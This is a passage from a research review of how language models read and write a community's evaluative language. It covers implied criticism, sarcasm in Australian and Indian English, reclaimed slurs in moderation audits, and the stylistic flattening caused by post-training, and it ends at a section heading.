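The check therefore provides little evidence about whether a current model can recognise an implied judgement. Testing that would require giving the model what a listener has, including the question that prompted the remark and the group it was made in. It would also require two answer keys. The speaker's rating shows what the speaker thought, and the guesses of community members who haven't seen the rating show what a listener could reasonably infer. If members can't tell that "It was interesting" came from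 someone who hated the talk, it isn't a mistake for a model to miss it too.

### Judging remarks and making them

A model that interprets remarks well may still choose its own badly. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) tested 14 models as both speakers and listeners on the same material. In one task, the question contained a false assumption, as in "How old is the current king of France?" As speakers, the models had to reject the assumption, and as listeners they had to judge whether an answer had rejected it. In another task, they chose between words such as "the" and "a", or judged someone else's choice. The last task was about logical conclusions.

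Many models performed better as listeners than as speakers. Mistral 7B rejected only 2% of the false assumptions in one set of questions, but judged over 30% of the answers correctly. In the word-choice task, Qwen3 14B was 56 percentage points more accurate as a listener than as a speaker. A correct judgement also did not predict a correct choice of word. Mistral 7B chose the right word in 59% of the items it had judged correctly and in 89% of those it had misjudged.

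The strongest models did not show this pattern. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the right word, but were 14 and 18 points less accurate as judges. GPT-5 was also perfect in both roles on the logic task. So the advantage for listening seems to reflect mainly a weakness in smaller models. The tasks didn't include politeness or implied verdicts, so we don't know which role is harder for a model in those cases.

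*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) comes a little closer to evaluation, because it uses scales. In its game, a speaker sees a number between two opposites, such as 70 on a scale from hot (0) to cold (100), and gives a clue like "early winter". A listener guesses the number. The best models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, guessed about as accurately as people. They were also fairly good at giving clues, and improved significantly when the researchers added RSA reasoning about what a listener would guess. Adding RSA did not clearly make their own guesses more accurate.

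The models' guesses were also less varied than people's, which could matter for a remark that divides a community, such as "It was interesting".

### Studies that vary the community

The polite-speech experiments described so far all varied the speaker's opinion and aims, but none varied the community. Yoon's participants all lived in the United States, and Zhao and Hawkins's writers and evaluators lived in the United States or Britain, but neither study compared groups. Zhao and Hawkins also described the speaker to the models in more detail, for example as an Asian man from Boston with 19 years of experience as a teacher. The added detail hardly changed the replies, and it described a person rather than how freely a group criticises.

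*Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* varied how a community speaks. People learned an artificial language in which the form that worked best was not always the most common one. They favoured the form that worked best, but shifted towards the forms they had recently seen. Language models given the same task relied almost entirely on their instructions. If this also holds for real feedback, a few sample comments from a polite forum may not be enough to make a model speak like its members, and the prompt should state the custom explicitly. The experiment tested how models choose a form, not how they interpret one.

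The evidence on reading comes from sarcasm, which often expresses blame in words of praise. A sentence such as "The sun is out and I am at work yay" may sound sarcastic to an Australian reader but not to an Indian one. For *BESSTIE*, Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2025) collected Australian, Indian and British texts and had people label them for sentiment and sarcasm. Models did worse on the Indian texts, which contain more dialect features and more mixing of languages. One of the researchers explains on the ADM+S Centre's website that most tests of language models use Standard American English, and that models often default to it even when the user writes in Irish or Indian English.

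These studies treat a whole country as the community, and the evidence that a given writer belongs to it is weak. *Experiences from Creating a Benchmark for Sentiment Classification for Varieties of English* (2024), which describes early work on the same project, points out that not everyone who posts a review in Australia uses Australian English. The same applies to India and Britain. Country-wide results therefore can't show how a model would read one Australian forum.

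Singh, Srirag and Joshi (2025), in *Nek Minit*, took 150 sarcastic texts each from the Australian and Indian parts of BESSTIE and 150 from an American dataset. They asked two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.2 3B, whether each text was sarcastic and, if so, why. The models could also answer that they needed more context. The table shows how often Gemma recognised the sarcasm.

| Prompt | American | Australian | Indian |
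|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 70% | 59% |
| Country named | not tested | 72% | 61% |
| Web search allowed | 93% | 74% | 85% |
| Five reasoning steps | 100% | 94% | 91% |

Naming the country, the easiest way to tell a model about a community, helped very little. Five worked examples of American sarcasm barely changed Gemma's results on the other two varieties and lowered Llama's from 55% to 35% on the Australian texts.

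Gemma's errors on the Indian and Australian texts had different causes. With the plain question, it responded to 43 of the 150 Indian texts with a request for more context, evidently because it lacked facts about local people, events or expressions. Web search reduced these requests to 4. On the Australian texts, its usual error was to take sarcasm for sincerity. It did this 36 times both with and without web search, presumably because nothing prompts a model to look something up when it detects nothing odd in a remark.

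The best prompt gave the model five steps, including separating real beliefs from pretended ones and drafting an explanation of the sarcasm before checking it. The gains are hard to interpret because, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, they tested only sarcastic texts. A program that always answered "sarcastic" would score 100%, and a prompt that asks for an explanation of the sarcasm pushes a model toward that answer. The explanations also scored higher, and their average for Australian texts rose from 2.9 to 4.0 out of 5. But if each missed text counted as zero in that average, the explanations for the detected texts averaged about 4.2 with either prompt.

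The comparison with American English is also flawed, because the American texts came from a different dataset and averaged 19 words, while the Australian ones averaged 48. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from the kind of text rather than the variety of English. A fairer test would use sincere and sarcastic comments from the same sort of forum in each country and report separately how often the model labels sincere comments as sarcastic.

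None of these studies tests whether a model interprets "It wasn't terrible" as praise in a blunt community and as criticism in a polite one. Written reviews with scores would make this fairly easy to test. One could collect reviews containing phrases like "interesting" or "not bad" from two communities, hide the scores, and ask a model and several members of each community how likely it is that the reviewer was satisfied. The answers should be percentages, because even in the polite community of the worked example, 15% of the poems described as "not terrible" were good. The model should also be given each review a second time, labelled with the other community's name. If its estimate stays the same but members of the two communities read the phrase differently, the estimate doesn't account for how freely each group criticises.

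## Slurs reclaimed by the groups they target

One post in a 2026 study of content moderation reads, in full, "this [n-word] DOUBLED DOWN????" Between Black friends it would probably be amused or admiring, but from a white stranger it could be racist abuse. A model may have learned both uses of the word and still be unable to identify which one applies, because that depends on who is speaking to whom, which the post doesn't show. Knowing that a comment comes from a hockey forum is usually enough to interpret "soft", but a reclaimed slur can be affectionate in one reply and contemptuous in the next reply in the same thread.

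*Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the speaker's identity affects whether a slur is judged harmful. Transgender and non-binary annotators judged posts containing slurs against LGBTQ people, assuming the author was either a member of the targeted group or an outsider. They labelled 15.5% of the posts harmful when they assumed a member wrote them and 82.4% when they assumed an outsider did. Part of this gap comes from the instructions, since nine of the eleven criteria for harm applied only to outsiders. The annotators were also more likely to label a member's post harmful if it applied the slur to someone else, and less likely to label an outsider's post harmful if it quoted or discussed the slur.

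### Pride and insular reclamation

The philosopher Robin Jeshion distinguishes two common kinds of reclamation, which *Slur Reclamation* (Jusińska, 2021) explains using "queer" and the n-word. In pride reclamation, as with "queer", members of the group use the word with open pride and present it to everyone as a fitting name for them. In insular reclamation, of which the n-word is the standard example, they use the word to express camaraderie in the face of oppression but do not offer it to outsiders. A model that has learned only that a word "has been reclaimed" would therefore have no basis for interpreting an outsider's use of it in a friendly tone.

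Jeshion argues that reclamation gives the word a new meaning. Some speakers break with the old convention, others imitate them, and eventually a new convention forms. The old convention can survive alongside it for a long time. Activists at the 1990 Pride parade in New York handed out flyers urging people to reclaim "queer", but other people continued to use it as an insult.

The philosopher Claudia Bianchi thinks that in many reclaimed uses a slur keeps its meaning, and members of the group echo it, often ironically, to distance themselves from the bigot's attitude. Their membership is strong evidence that they do not share that attitude. An outsider may not share it either, but has trouble making this clear, especially to anyone the remark was not addressed to, which nearly always includes a moderation system.

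A model has to learn a second sense of the word if Jeshion is right, whereas on Bianchi's account it has to recognise an implied judgement. Jusińska argues that the accounts are compatible, because ironic uses can spread until they become a new meaning. The model's task would then depend on how established the new meaning is. Knowing the newer sense may be enough for most uses of "queer", but to interpret a slur that people still use ironically, a model needs evidence about the speaker.

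### How much members agree

The natural way to get a right answer is to ask members of the group, as Chance, Pattichis and colleagues did in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (April 2026; "IYKYK" stands for "if you know, you know"). They selected 100 posts for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (against gay men and other LGBTQ people) and the b-word (against women). Twenty-one people completed the task, each judging the posts for one slur that their own community has reclaimed. Among other things, they said whether each use was pride reclamation, insular reclamation or neither, whether it was derogatory, and whom it targeted. They also said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post if its author was a member of the group, and if the author was not.

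The table gives the average agreement over all seven questions (Krippendorff's alpha) and the share of answers in favour of reporting.

| Slur | Agreement | Report if author is a member | Report if author is an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.06 | 24% | 54% |
| f-word | 0.15 | 29% | 56% |
| b-word | 0.21 | 41% | 56% |

The speaker's identity again matters a great deal, and this time the difference isn't built into a definition. But members often disagreed about individual posts. The highest agreement on any question was 0.33, on whether a use of the b-word was derogatory. For the n-word, 73% of the labels were one of the two kinds of reclamation. Treating these as one label gives an alpha of −0.025, which means that two members gave the same answer for about 60% of the posts, about as often as if each had labelled 73% of the posts "reclaimed" at random.

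Some of the disagreement came from missing context. One post used the b-word for certain women and said they "want a lemonade moment so bad". One reader took this as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. A few posts contained no slur, because the b-word referred to a dog or the f-word to cigarettes.

Seeing the whole thread might have settled the lemonade post, but interviews with seven of the annotators suggest other reasons for disagreement that more context would not remove. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word because they saw it as the language of cisgender gay men. Another interviewee said that the b-word is used more explicitly to attack women in several countries outside the United States. Interviewees also said that older speakers tend to use the b-word only as an insult. One person heard more malice in the n-word when it ended in "-er" than in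 "-a".

The sample was small and unusual. Chance and colleagues recruited annotators through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in Machine Learning, so the annotators were close to AI research, and some were not native speakers of English. The researchers do not claim that the annotators represent their communities. They also favoured posts that an automatic classifier had rated either highly toxic or not toxic, and 141 of the 300 posts came from DynaHate, a dataset that people wrote to fool hate-speech detectors. Those texts had no real speaker addressing a real audience, so it makes little sense to ask whether their author belonged to the targeted group.

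Agreement isn't always low. The annotators in the 2024 study reached a kappa of 0.76 overall, but they judged only slurs against LGBTQ people, and the researchers discarded 88 cases with opposite answers. It is unclear whether they calculated kappa before or after discarding these cases. The study's detailed definition of harm probably also helped. A definition can produce agreement by settling in advance the points on which group members differ, but kappa then measures how well people apply the definition, not how they would judge on their own.

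### Tests of moderation systems

People complained about automatic moderation of queer speech before the current language models existed. Dorn and colleagues cite an earlier finding that Perspective API, a widely used program that scores comments for toxicity, rated tweets by contestants on a drag queen television show as more toxic than tweets by white nationalists. For their own test, they took 109 tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles and replaced the slur in each with others from a list of eight. They then had GPT-3.5, Llama 2, Mistral and two older toxicity classifiers rate the tweets for harm.

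The language models did worst on posts whose wording showed that the author belonged to the group the slur targets, for example through the phrase "some of us". Their F1 scores for detecting harm in these posts were at most 0.24 with any prompt. F1 scores tend to be low when few posts are harmful, but with the plain prompt, only 5% of the posts that GPT-3.5 flagged were harmful, so 19 out of 20 removals would have been mistakes.

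Perspective API had a similar bias in the 2026 annotation study, scoring posts containing the n-word roughly as if outsiders had written them all. It gave every such post a score of at least 0.40 for attacking someone's identity. On average, its scores differed by 0.14 from the share of members who would report the post if an outsider had written it, and by 0.42 from the share who would report it if a member had.

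Perspective API is now closing, and platforms are turning to language models instead. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight such systems on the same 300 posts. Four were general models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and WildChat, a small model based on Llama), and four were built for moderation (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard). The models date from about 2024 or earlier, so the scores do not describe today's leading models.

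The correct label for each post was the one most members chose, with pride and insular reclamation counted as one category. Across the three slurs, the systems' agreement with the majority ranged from a kappa of −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, where only Llama 3 had a positive kappa (0.04). About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation were right more often than a program that always answered "reclaimed" would be, and only with a longer prompt that included definitions.

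WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one, so it failed completely to tell them apart. But it was designed to detect harmful requests to chatbots, and the posts were not requests. LlamaGuard 3 and ShieldGemma don't classify slurs as reclaimed or derogatory either. Chance and Chang counted each flag from these systems as a "derogatory" label, although a post can use a slur affectionately and break a rule for some other reason. Still, a platform that removed every post WildGuard flagged would have removed all the reclaimed uses in the test.

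Models built for moderation did not consistently do better than general models. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, the general model it is based on, but GPT-4o, also a general model, did slightly better than Omni-Moderation.

### Adding definitions to the prompt

One possible remedy is to define reclamation for the model. The audit's short prompt asked only whether a slur was reclaimed or derogatory and in what context it appeared. The longer prompt explained that a slur is reclaimed when members of the community use it to show pride, camaraderie or a shared identity, and derogatory when it conveys a low opinion. It also defined eight contexts, such as quotation and sarcasm.

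When given the definitions, GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 moved closer to the members' judgements. For each of the three slurs, Gemma 2 changed more labels from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Llama 3 and WildChat got worse, because most of the labels they changed had been right. LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard have fixed policies, so the researchers could not test the definitions on them.

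The definitions may not account for all of the improvement. Members assumed that the author was one of them when they judged whether a slur was reclaimed, but only the longer prompt included this assumption, so the short prompt gave the models a different task from the members'. A fairer comparison would add to the short prompt the assumption alone, then the definitions alone, and then both.

On the harder task of identifying the context, the definitions raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 35% to 40% but lowered WildChat's from 28% to 5%, less than half of what random guessing among the eight categories would give. With the definitions, WildChat used only three of the categories, regardless of the post's content.

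The models' explanations changed more uniformly. Chance and Chang identified their most characteristic words with a score that favours words frequent in some explanations but absent from many others. With the short prompt, explanations for reclaimed uses of the b-word contained "affectionately" and "playful", while those for the f-word mentioned relationships and LGBTQ identity. With the longer prompt, "identity", "camaraderie" and "pride" dominated for all three slurs. "Reclamatory", a word used in the longer prompt but not the short one, became the most characteristic word in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory.

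Chance and Chang conclude that the definitions changed how models justified their decisions more than how they made them. The word counts support only the claim about justification. A careful human moderator would also quote the rule when explaining a removal, and the word "camaraderie" in an explanation doesn't show whether the model looked for camaraderie in the post. The counts also include negated words. "Positive" was one of the most characteristic words for derogatory uses because models wrote that there was no sign of positive intent.

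ShieldGemma needed a different change because it takes a written policy and returns the probability that a post violates it. A probability above 0.5 counts as a flag. When the researchers added a statement to its hate-speech policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, its F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the audit. But the average probability also fell for derogatory uses, by 0.06, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed ones.

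Suppose a new definition lowers ShieldGemma's score for a reclaimed post from 0.60 to 0.47 and its score for a hateful post from 0.55 to 0.49. With a threshold of 0.5, ShieldGemma flagged both posts before the change and flags neither now. The F1 score improves because the reclaimed post is now classified correctly, but the platform misses the hateful one. Raising the threshold to just over 0.6 would have had the same effect on these two posts without a new definition.

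This measure favors lenient systems. Because 59% of the posts are reclaimed uses, a program that never flagged anything would get an F1 of 0.74, well above ShieldGemma's 0.64. Anyone testing such a change should therefore also report how many hateful posts the system misses.

The mix of slurs probably explains part of the larger average fall in scores for reclaimed posts, because b-word posts made up a large share of the derogatory ones and their scores hardly moved. On the n-word, the falls for reclaimed and derogatory posts were almost equal (0.15 and 0.13), and on the b-word, scores fell slightly more for derogatory posts. These figures make it doubtful that ShieldGemma had learned to separate reclaimed posts from hateful ones, even partly.

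Worked examples may help more than definitions. In the 2024 study, only 19% of the members' posts that Llama 2 flagged were actually harmful. Telling the model that the author was a member barely changed the figure (18%). Adding four examples with explanations raised it to 40%, so most flags were still wrong. With the examples, the model also missed more of the harmful posts (22%, up from 10%).

### What low agreement with members shows

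The standard in the audit was a majority vote among people who often disagreed, so even a member of the group might not match it very well. A kappa near zero therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model misunderstands reclaimed language.

An illustrative example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that half the posts lean towards "reclaimed", so that each member has a 70% chance of calling them reclaimed, and the other half lean equally far towards "derogatory". Two members then agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), which gives a kappa of 0.16, close to the study's figure for the f-word. Five members vote on each post, and their majority matches the way the post leans 84% of the time. A sixth member would agree with that majority in

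0.7 × 0.84 + 0.3 × 0.16 ≈ 63%

of cases, for a kappa of about 0.27. That is near the top of the range in the audit, yet this person understands the slur exactly as well as the other five. An ideal model that always recognised which way a post leans would reach 0.67.

A kappa of 0.27 could therefore mean that a model does as well as an ordinary member. For the n-word, members agreed no better than chance on whether a use was reclaimed, so a member tested against the rest would also be expected to score about zero. The models' low kappas on the n-word therefore can't show that they understand it less well than members do, or less well than they understand the b-word.

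Other evidence of unequal treatment doesn't depend on a majority vote. LlamaGuard 3 flagged posts with the n-word and the f-word at the highest rates, even when the use was reclaimed. When explaining reclaimed uses of the n-word, the general models rarely named the Black community until the prompt mentioned in-group use, though they named LGBTQ people without that cue. Disagreement among community members also can't justify WildGuard's results, since it treated every reclaimed post the same way.

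*MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test that allows a rough comparison between human agreement and the scores of automatic systems. In this competition, 19 teams had to detect reclaimed uses of LGBTQ-related terms in three languages. Five native speakers labelled each post, and the organisers tried to balance LGBTQ and other annotators. The scores below are macro-F1.

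| Language | Annotators' agreement (alpha) | Reclaimed posts | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.60 | 346 of 1,811 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.30 | 221 of 1,461 | 0.78 |
| English | 0.16 | 147 of 1,711 | 0.64 |

The systems did best in Italian, where annotators agreed most, as expected if disagreement limits the score. But Italian also had the most reclaimed examples to learn from and the easiest clues. Some Italian spellings occurred only in reclaimed posts in the test set, while "trans" almost never counted as reclaimed. *MilaNLP at MultiPRIDE* (Crescenzi, Muti and Nozza, 2026) reports strong results from a simple statistical classifier that used only the frequencies of words and letter sequences, so a high score can come from recognising typical vocabulary. The best English system used Claude 4.5 Haiku, a newer model than those in the audit, but its score of 0.64 is modest, since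 always answering "not reclaimed" would score about 0.48.

A fairer test of a model would leave out each member in turn and compare both that person's judgements and the model's with the majority view of the other members. The model could also estimate what share of members would call a post reclaimed, which would give it credit for recognising disagreement in the community. Posts on which all members agree deserve a separate score, but Chance and colleagues found full agreement on only 11% to 13% of posts, even with the two kinds of reclamation combined.

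### Adding information about the speaker

A platform could give the model the author's profile as evidence of the speaker's identity, but this helped little in *MultiPRIDE*, which let teams use authors' short biographies for Italian and Spanish. More than half of the systems that entered both versions of the task did worse with the biographies, and the largest gain was about 0.03. Teams blamed biographies such as "Music lover", which contain nothing relevant. Even a biography that identifies the author as gay doesn't show whether the person being addressed is a friend.

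A model could guess whether someone belongs to the targeted group from their posts and contacts, but Chance and colleagues oppose this because it would support surveillance. A wrong guess could also make moderation worse, and even a correct one could expose someone who has chosen to keep their sexuality private.

Chance and Chang suggest leaving cases that depend on the speaker to human reviewers and involving the communities concerned. Reviewers who see only the post will have the same problem as the model, so they need to see at least the surrounding thread. They also need a way to handle posts that members of the community disagree about, because if only one reviewer judges such a post, the outcome depends on who that reviewer is.

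## Whether models write in a community's register

As with implied judgements, a model may understand a community's remarks well but still write poor ones. Suppose a member of a hockey forum posts a clip of a save, and others reply "filthy" and "insane save". A model might reply, "What an incredible display of athleticism and composure!" The comment is correctly positive, but members would probably take it for sarcasm or advertising.

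### Multidimensional analysis

Linguists measure register by counting features of grammar and vocabulary. The standard method is multidimensional analysis, which Douglas Biber introduced in 1988. He counted 67 features, such as contractions and past-tense verbs, in texts from 23 registers. He then reduced the 67 counts to six dimensions using factor analysis, which finds features whose rates rise and fall together.

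Dimension 1 runs from "involved" to "informational". These two sentences praise the same save from opposite ends of it:

- "I think that's insane, he just doesn't get rattled."
- "The goaltender's exceptional composure under sustained pressure prevented a certain goal."

The first sentence has a verb for a mental state ("think"), contractions, a first-person pronoun, the present tense and the emphatic "just". The second has mostly nouns, long words and adjectives placed before nouns. Each feature has a loading, which measures how strongly it belongs to one end of the dimension. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) reprints a list from Biber in which emphatics have a loading of 0.74 and nouns have a loading of −0.80. A program scores a text by calculating how far each feature's rate is above or below average. Involved features raise the score,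 and informational ones lower it.

Hedges ("sort of") and amplifiers ("absolutely") also belong to the involved end of dimension 1, so the dimension partly measures how people praise. But the method counts "insane" and "exceptional" simply as adjectives, so a model could match a forum's grammar and still use praise words that no member would.

### How closely models match human registers

In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) applied the method to 16 models in English and Czech. They gave each model the first 500 words of a human text and compared its continuation with the real one. Human writers' style also drifts within a text, so the researchers divided each model's average shift by the standard error of that drift.

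In English, most models moved towards the informational end of dimension 1. They were also more explicit than the human writers about what they were referring to, whereas people replying on a forum can assume that everyone has seen the clip. The base version of Llama 3.1, which had only been pretrained, came closest to human style, with a shift about as large as the human drift. In Czech, the best model was Claude 3 Opus, but its score of almost 40 was about as bad as the worst results in English.

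Some of the difference between the languages comes from the scoring. The Czech score combines eight dimensions and the English score six, so equal shifts on every dimension would make the Czech score 15% higher. A score of 40 doesn't mean a single text would look very odd to a reader, because standard errors shrink as the number of texts grows.

Nieth and colleagues prompted models with a description of a situation, such as who was talking and about what, rather than a text to continue, so the models had to infer the register. They tested seven instruction-tuned open models on conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, news, and stories from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts. For each register, they compared 600 texts per model with 600 human ones, using a distance that is zero only if the texts' features have the same distribution in both sets. A model whose texts all resemble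 the human average would therefore score badly.

In every register, the writing of all seven models differed more from the human texts than two human samples differed from each other. Conversation was among the hardest registers, and all the models wrote in a less involved style than people did. The Qwen 3 models came closest on conversation, stories and news, and Apertus 70B came closest on the other two, so a good result in one register is weak evidence about another. Adding one to three human examples to the prompt usually helped only a little. Llama 3.1 8B improved a lot on stories and news, but on conversation it did better with one example than with two or three.

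In *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared 50 student essays and 50 Wikipedia entries with texts that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote on the same topics in November 2023. When they asked it to "pretend to be a college student" or to write "a 1,000-word encyclopedia page", its essays and entries were indistinguishable from each other on the main dimension of variation in common words like "the" and "not". When they asked for "a college argumentative essay" or "a Wikipedia article", its essays and entries clearly differed, though less than the human ones did.

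The researchers conclude that ChatGPT varies its register only with careful and explicit prompting. But they had not tested or refined either of their two sets of prompts beforehand, and the plainer set worked better. Only the other set asked for 1,000 words, so it is unclear whether the wording or the requested length explains the difference.

They also found that adjectives before a noun ("an insane save") were typical of ChatGPT and Wikipedia, while adjectives after a verb ("that save was insane") were typical of student essays. A model can therefore use a forum's praise word in a construction that sounds too formal.

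### Whether post-training narrows register

The best evidence that post-training changes a model's style comes from comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version, since both have the same pretraining. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, compared the two versions for two sizes of Llama 3 and also tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. They gave each model about 500 words from each of 12,000 human texts and asked for 500 more in the same style. The base models used most grammatical features at close to human rates, but the instruction-tuned models wrote dense prose full of nouns. GPT-4o used present participial clauses, such as "evading Show's heavy blows", 5.3 times as often as people. The larger models were no closer to human style than the smaller ones.

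Even this comparison changes more than the training, because a base model continues a text directly, while a tuned model has to follow an instruction to continue it. Milička and colleagues found that the tuned version of Llama 3.1 failed completely on some texts, and such failures make the average difference in style look larger. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compares older base models with newer tuned ones, so it can't separate the effect of tuning from other changes between the generations.

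Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, had four versions of one model, OLMo 32B, continue stories from *The New Yorker*, a writing workshop and a self-publishing site. The versions came from the end of pretraining and from three later stages: fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. The human stories differed in style between the three sources, but more than 90% of that difference was gone in the final model's continuations. A model that flattens these differences may well also flatten the difference in style between two forums.

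Only the last three versions received the same kind of prompt, so comparisons among them best isolate the effect of training. Some of the flattening also came before post-training. People alternate between staying on a topic and jumping to another. The base model's jumps were already 8% more even than people's, and by the final stage they were 22% more even.

The stage of post-training that most reduces the variety of a model's output differs between models. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), it was fine-tuning in a model with 7 billion parameters and preference training in one with 13 billion. The loss of variety also depends on the training recipe. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers to each question and counted how often all ten were alike. This happened for 4% of questions with the model Zephyr and 0.5% with Tülu 3, which had a different recipe for preference training.

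Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026), in *The Deontic Gap*, emphasize the training data more. They studied words of obligation, which people often use to assign blame, as in "you should have told her". Their data included top-rated comments from r/AmItheAsshole, a forum where members judge one another's conduct, and crowdsourced replies to requests for advice. In both, people used words like "should" and "have to" about 50 times per 10,000 words, while eleven language models used them 13 to 34 times. Hart and colleagues argue that models from different developers share this gap because they all learned mainly from formal writing.

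But these models had all been post-trained as assistants, so the comparison can't rule out post-training as the cause. One of the researchers' own tests also went against their explanation that models absorb the norms of published prose. If that were right, models should come closest to human rates on expressions that have become more common in books. For positive expressions like "should" and "have to", the correlation was weakly in the opposite direction.

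A model's family also affects how it writes. Nieth and colleagues found that models of one family wrote alike even when they differed greatly in size. Milička and colleagues found no such pattern among models from one company, perhaps because they compared different generations. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models released from 2024 to 2026. The models tended to give similar content, but each had its own ways of opening and closing a reply. These habits emerged during fine-tuning, and preference training then changed some of them. Newer models repeated themselves more but were less alike on most measures. A forum's members may therefore learn to recognise a particular model's praise.

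The wording of the prompt seems to matter less, though the evidence is mixed. Nieth and colleagues tried five versions of their conversation prompt, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. In Milička's English test, however, replacing a short instruction with ChatGPT's long standard prompt changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's style so much that it was closer to the style of newer OpenAI models than to its own style under the short instruction.

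Post-training is the best-supported explanation for the formal style of English-language models, because base models with the same training data write more like people. Training data probably limits what any later stage of training can preserve. For Czech, Milička and colleagues could not find a base model that worked properly.

### Praise words, intensifiers and hedges

Reinhart and colleagues also found that GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did and "intricate" 119 times as often, and that GPT-4o Mini used "vibrant" 92 times as often. The tuned models used some obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people did, which would matter in a forum where members swear when they are impressed. Both GPT-4o models used downtoners such as "barely" and "nearly" more often than people did, while all the Llama models used them less often.

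Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause of such habits. They had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 medical abstracts. The tuned model used "nuanced" over 8,000% more often than the base model. That percentage is based on only one or two uses by the base model, but the tuned model's rate of 51 per million words is still striking.

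Juzek and Ward then showed people pairs of abstracts with similar content, one of which had many more of the words that the tuned model favoured. In 4,039 ratings, people preferred that version 52.4% of the time. Training on millions of such choices could turn a slight preference into a strong habit, though the researchers didn't train a model to check this. Most of the raters lived in Africa, because the researchers wanted a group like the workers whom AI companies often hire. Such workers may not prefer the same words of praise as the members of a hockey forum.

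Models also add adjectives when they edit people's writing. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), three models revised human drafts and used 57% to 90% more adjectives and 40% to 60% fewer pronouns. When asked for minimal edits, they still used 40% to 87% more adjectives. A community member who asks a model to tidy up a comment may therefore get it back in a different register.

The most direct evidence about evaluation comes from academic book reviews. According to Hart and colleagues, Yao and Liu (2025) found that ChatGPT used more expressions of attitude than human reviewers but fewer hedges and fewer references to itself, so its judgements were less clearly marked as one reviewer's opinion.

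None of these studies compares how models and community members use praise words in different communities. Several use text from Reddit, but they measure grammar, emotion or words of obligation. One can't infer from them whether a model overpraises more in r/sports than in r/TwoX.

### A check against members' replies

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) used a design that a moderator can adapt. They had nine open models reply to the same posts as real users of X, Bluesky and r/politics, and trained a classifier to tell the models' replies from the users'. With a description of the user in the prompt, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time, and the description did not make the replies harder to tell apart. Adding ten of the user's earlier replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by about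 2% to 6%, and adding related posts by the same user lowered it by another 2% to 10%. Emotional tone remained one of the clearest differences, and the replies that sounded more human were less similar in content to what the users had written.

To check whether a model praises posts the way members do, a moderator could pick 100 recent posts and take one random member reply to each. The choice is random because top-rated replies would show what members admire, which may differ from how they usually write. The model then replies to the same posts twice, once with no examples and once with ten member replies to other posts. Without knowing who wrote each reply, members count its praise words and rate the strength of its praise from 1 to 5. Members do the rating because "solid" may be the highest compliment in one forum and a polite dismissal in another. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

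| Measure | Members | Model, no examples | Model, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with praise | 40% | 90% | 70% |
| Praise words per reply | 0.6 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Praise words per 100 words | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Average strength of praise | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |

Per reply, the model uses five times as many praise words as members do. Its rate per 100 words is close to theirs only because its replies are much longer. The examples close about half of the gap in strength between its praise and theirs, so the model still sounds too enthusiastic.

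An average can also hide copying. If members call a save "filthy" in 5% of their replies and the model does so in 40%, it has probably copied the word from the examples and overused it. Repeating the test with ten different examples would show how much the result depends on which ones are chosen. If examples from another forum help just as much, the model has probably learned to be brief and informal, but not how this forum gives praise.

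The moderator should also compare how strongly the model praises posts that members liked and posts that they didn't. A model that praises everything moderately could match the members' average while praising bad posts as strongly as good ones.

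## Applying a community's rules and standards of quality

Moderators have to turn words of praise and blame into decisions. Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) collected 67,545 different rules from 5,225 Reddit communities for *Reddit Rules and Rulers*. Many such rules depend on an evaluative word. *Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) lists "Be civil" and "No low-quality posts" among the common ones. To apply such a rule, a model has to know how much civility or quality the forum's moderators require, which the rule seldom states.

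People who write these rules sometimes think the rules are clearer than they are. In *The forum rules are contradictory*, BestPudgeNA (2019) asked on a game forum how a rule could both forbid insults and call people's posts "low-effort". A moderator replied that low effort is "mostly objective" and gave examples, such as a single sentence that does not promote conversation. But someone still has to judge whether a sentence promotes conversation.

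### One answer under two rules

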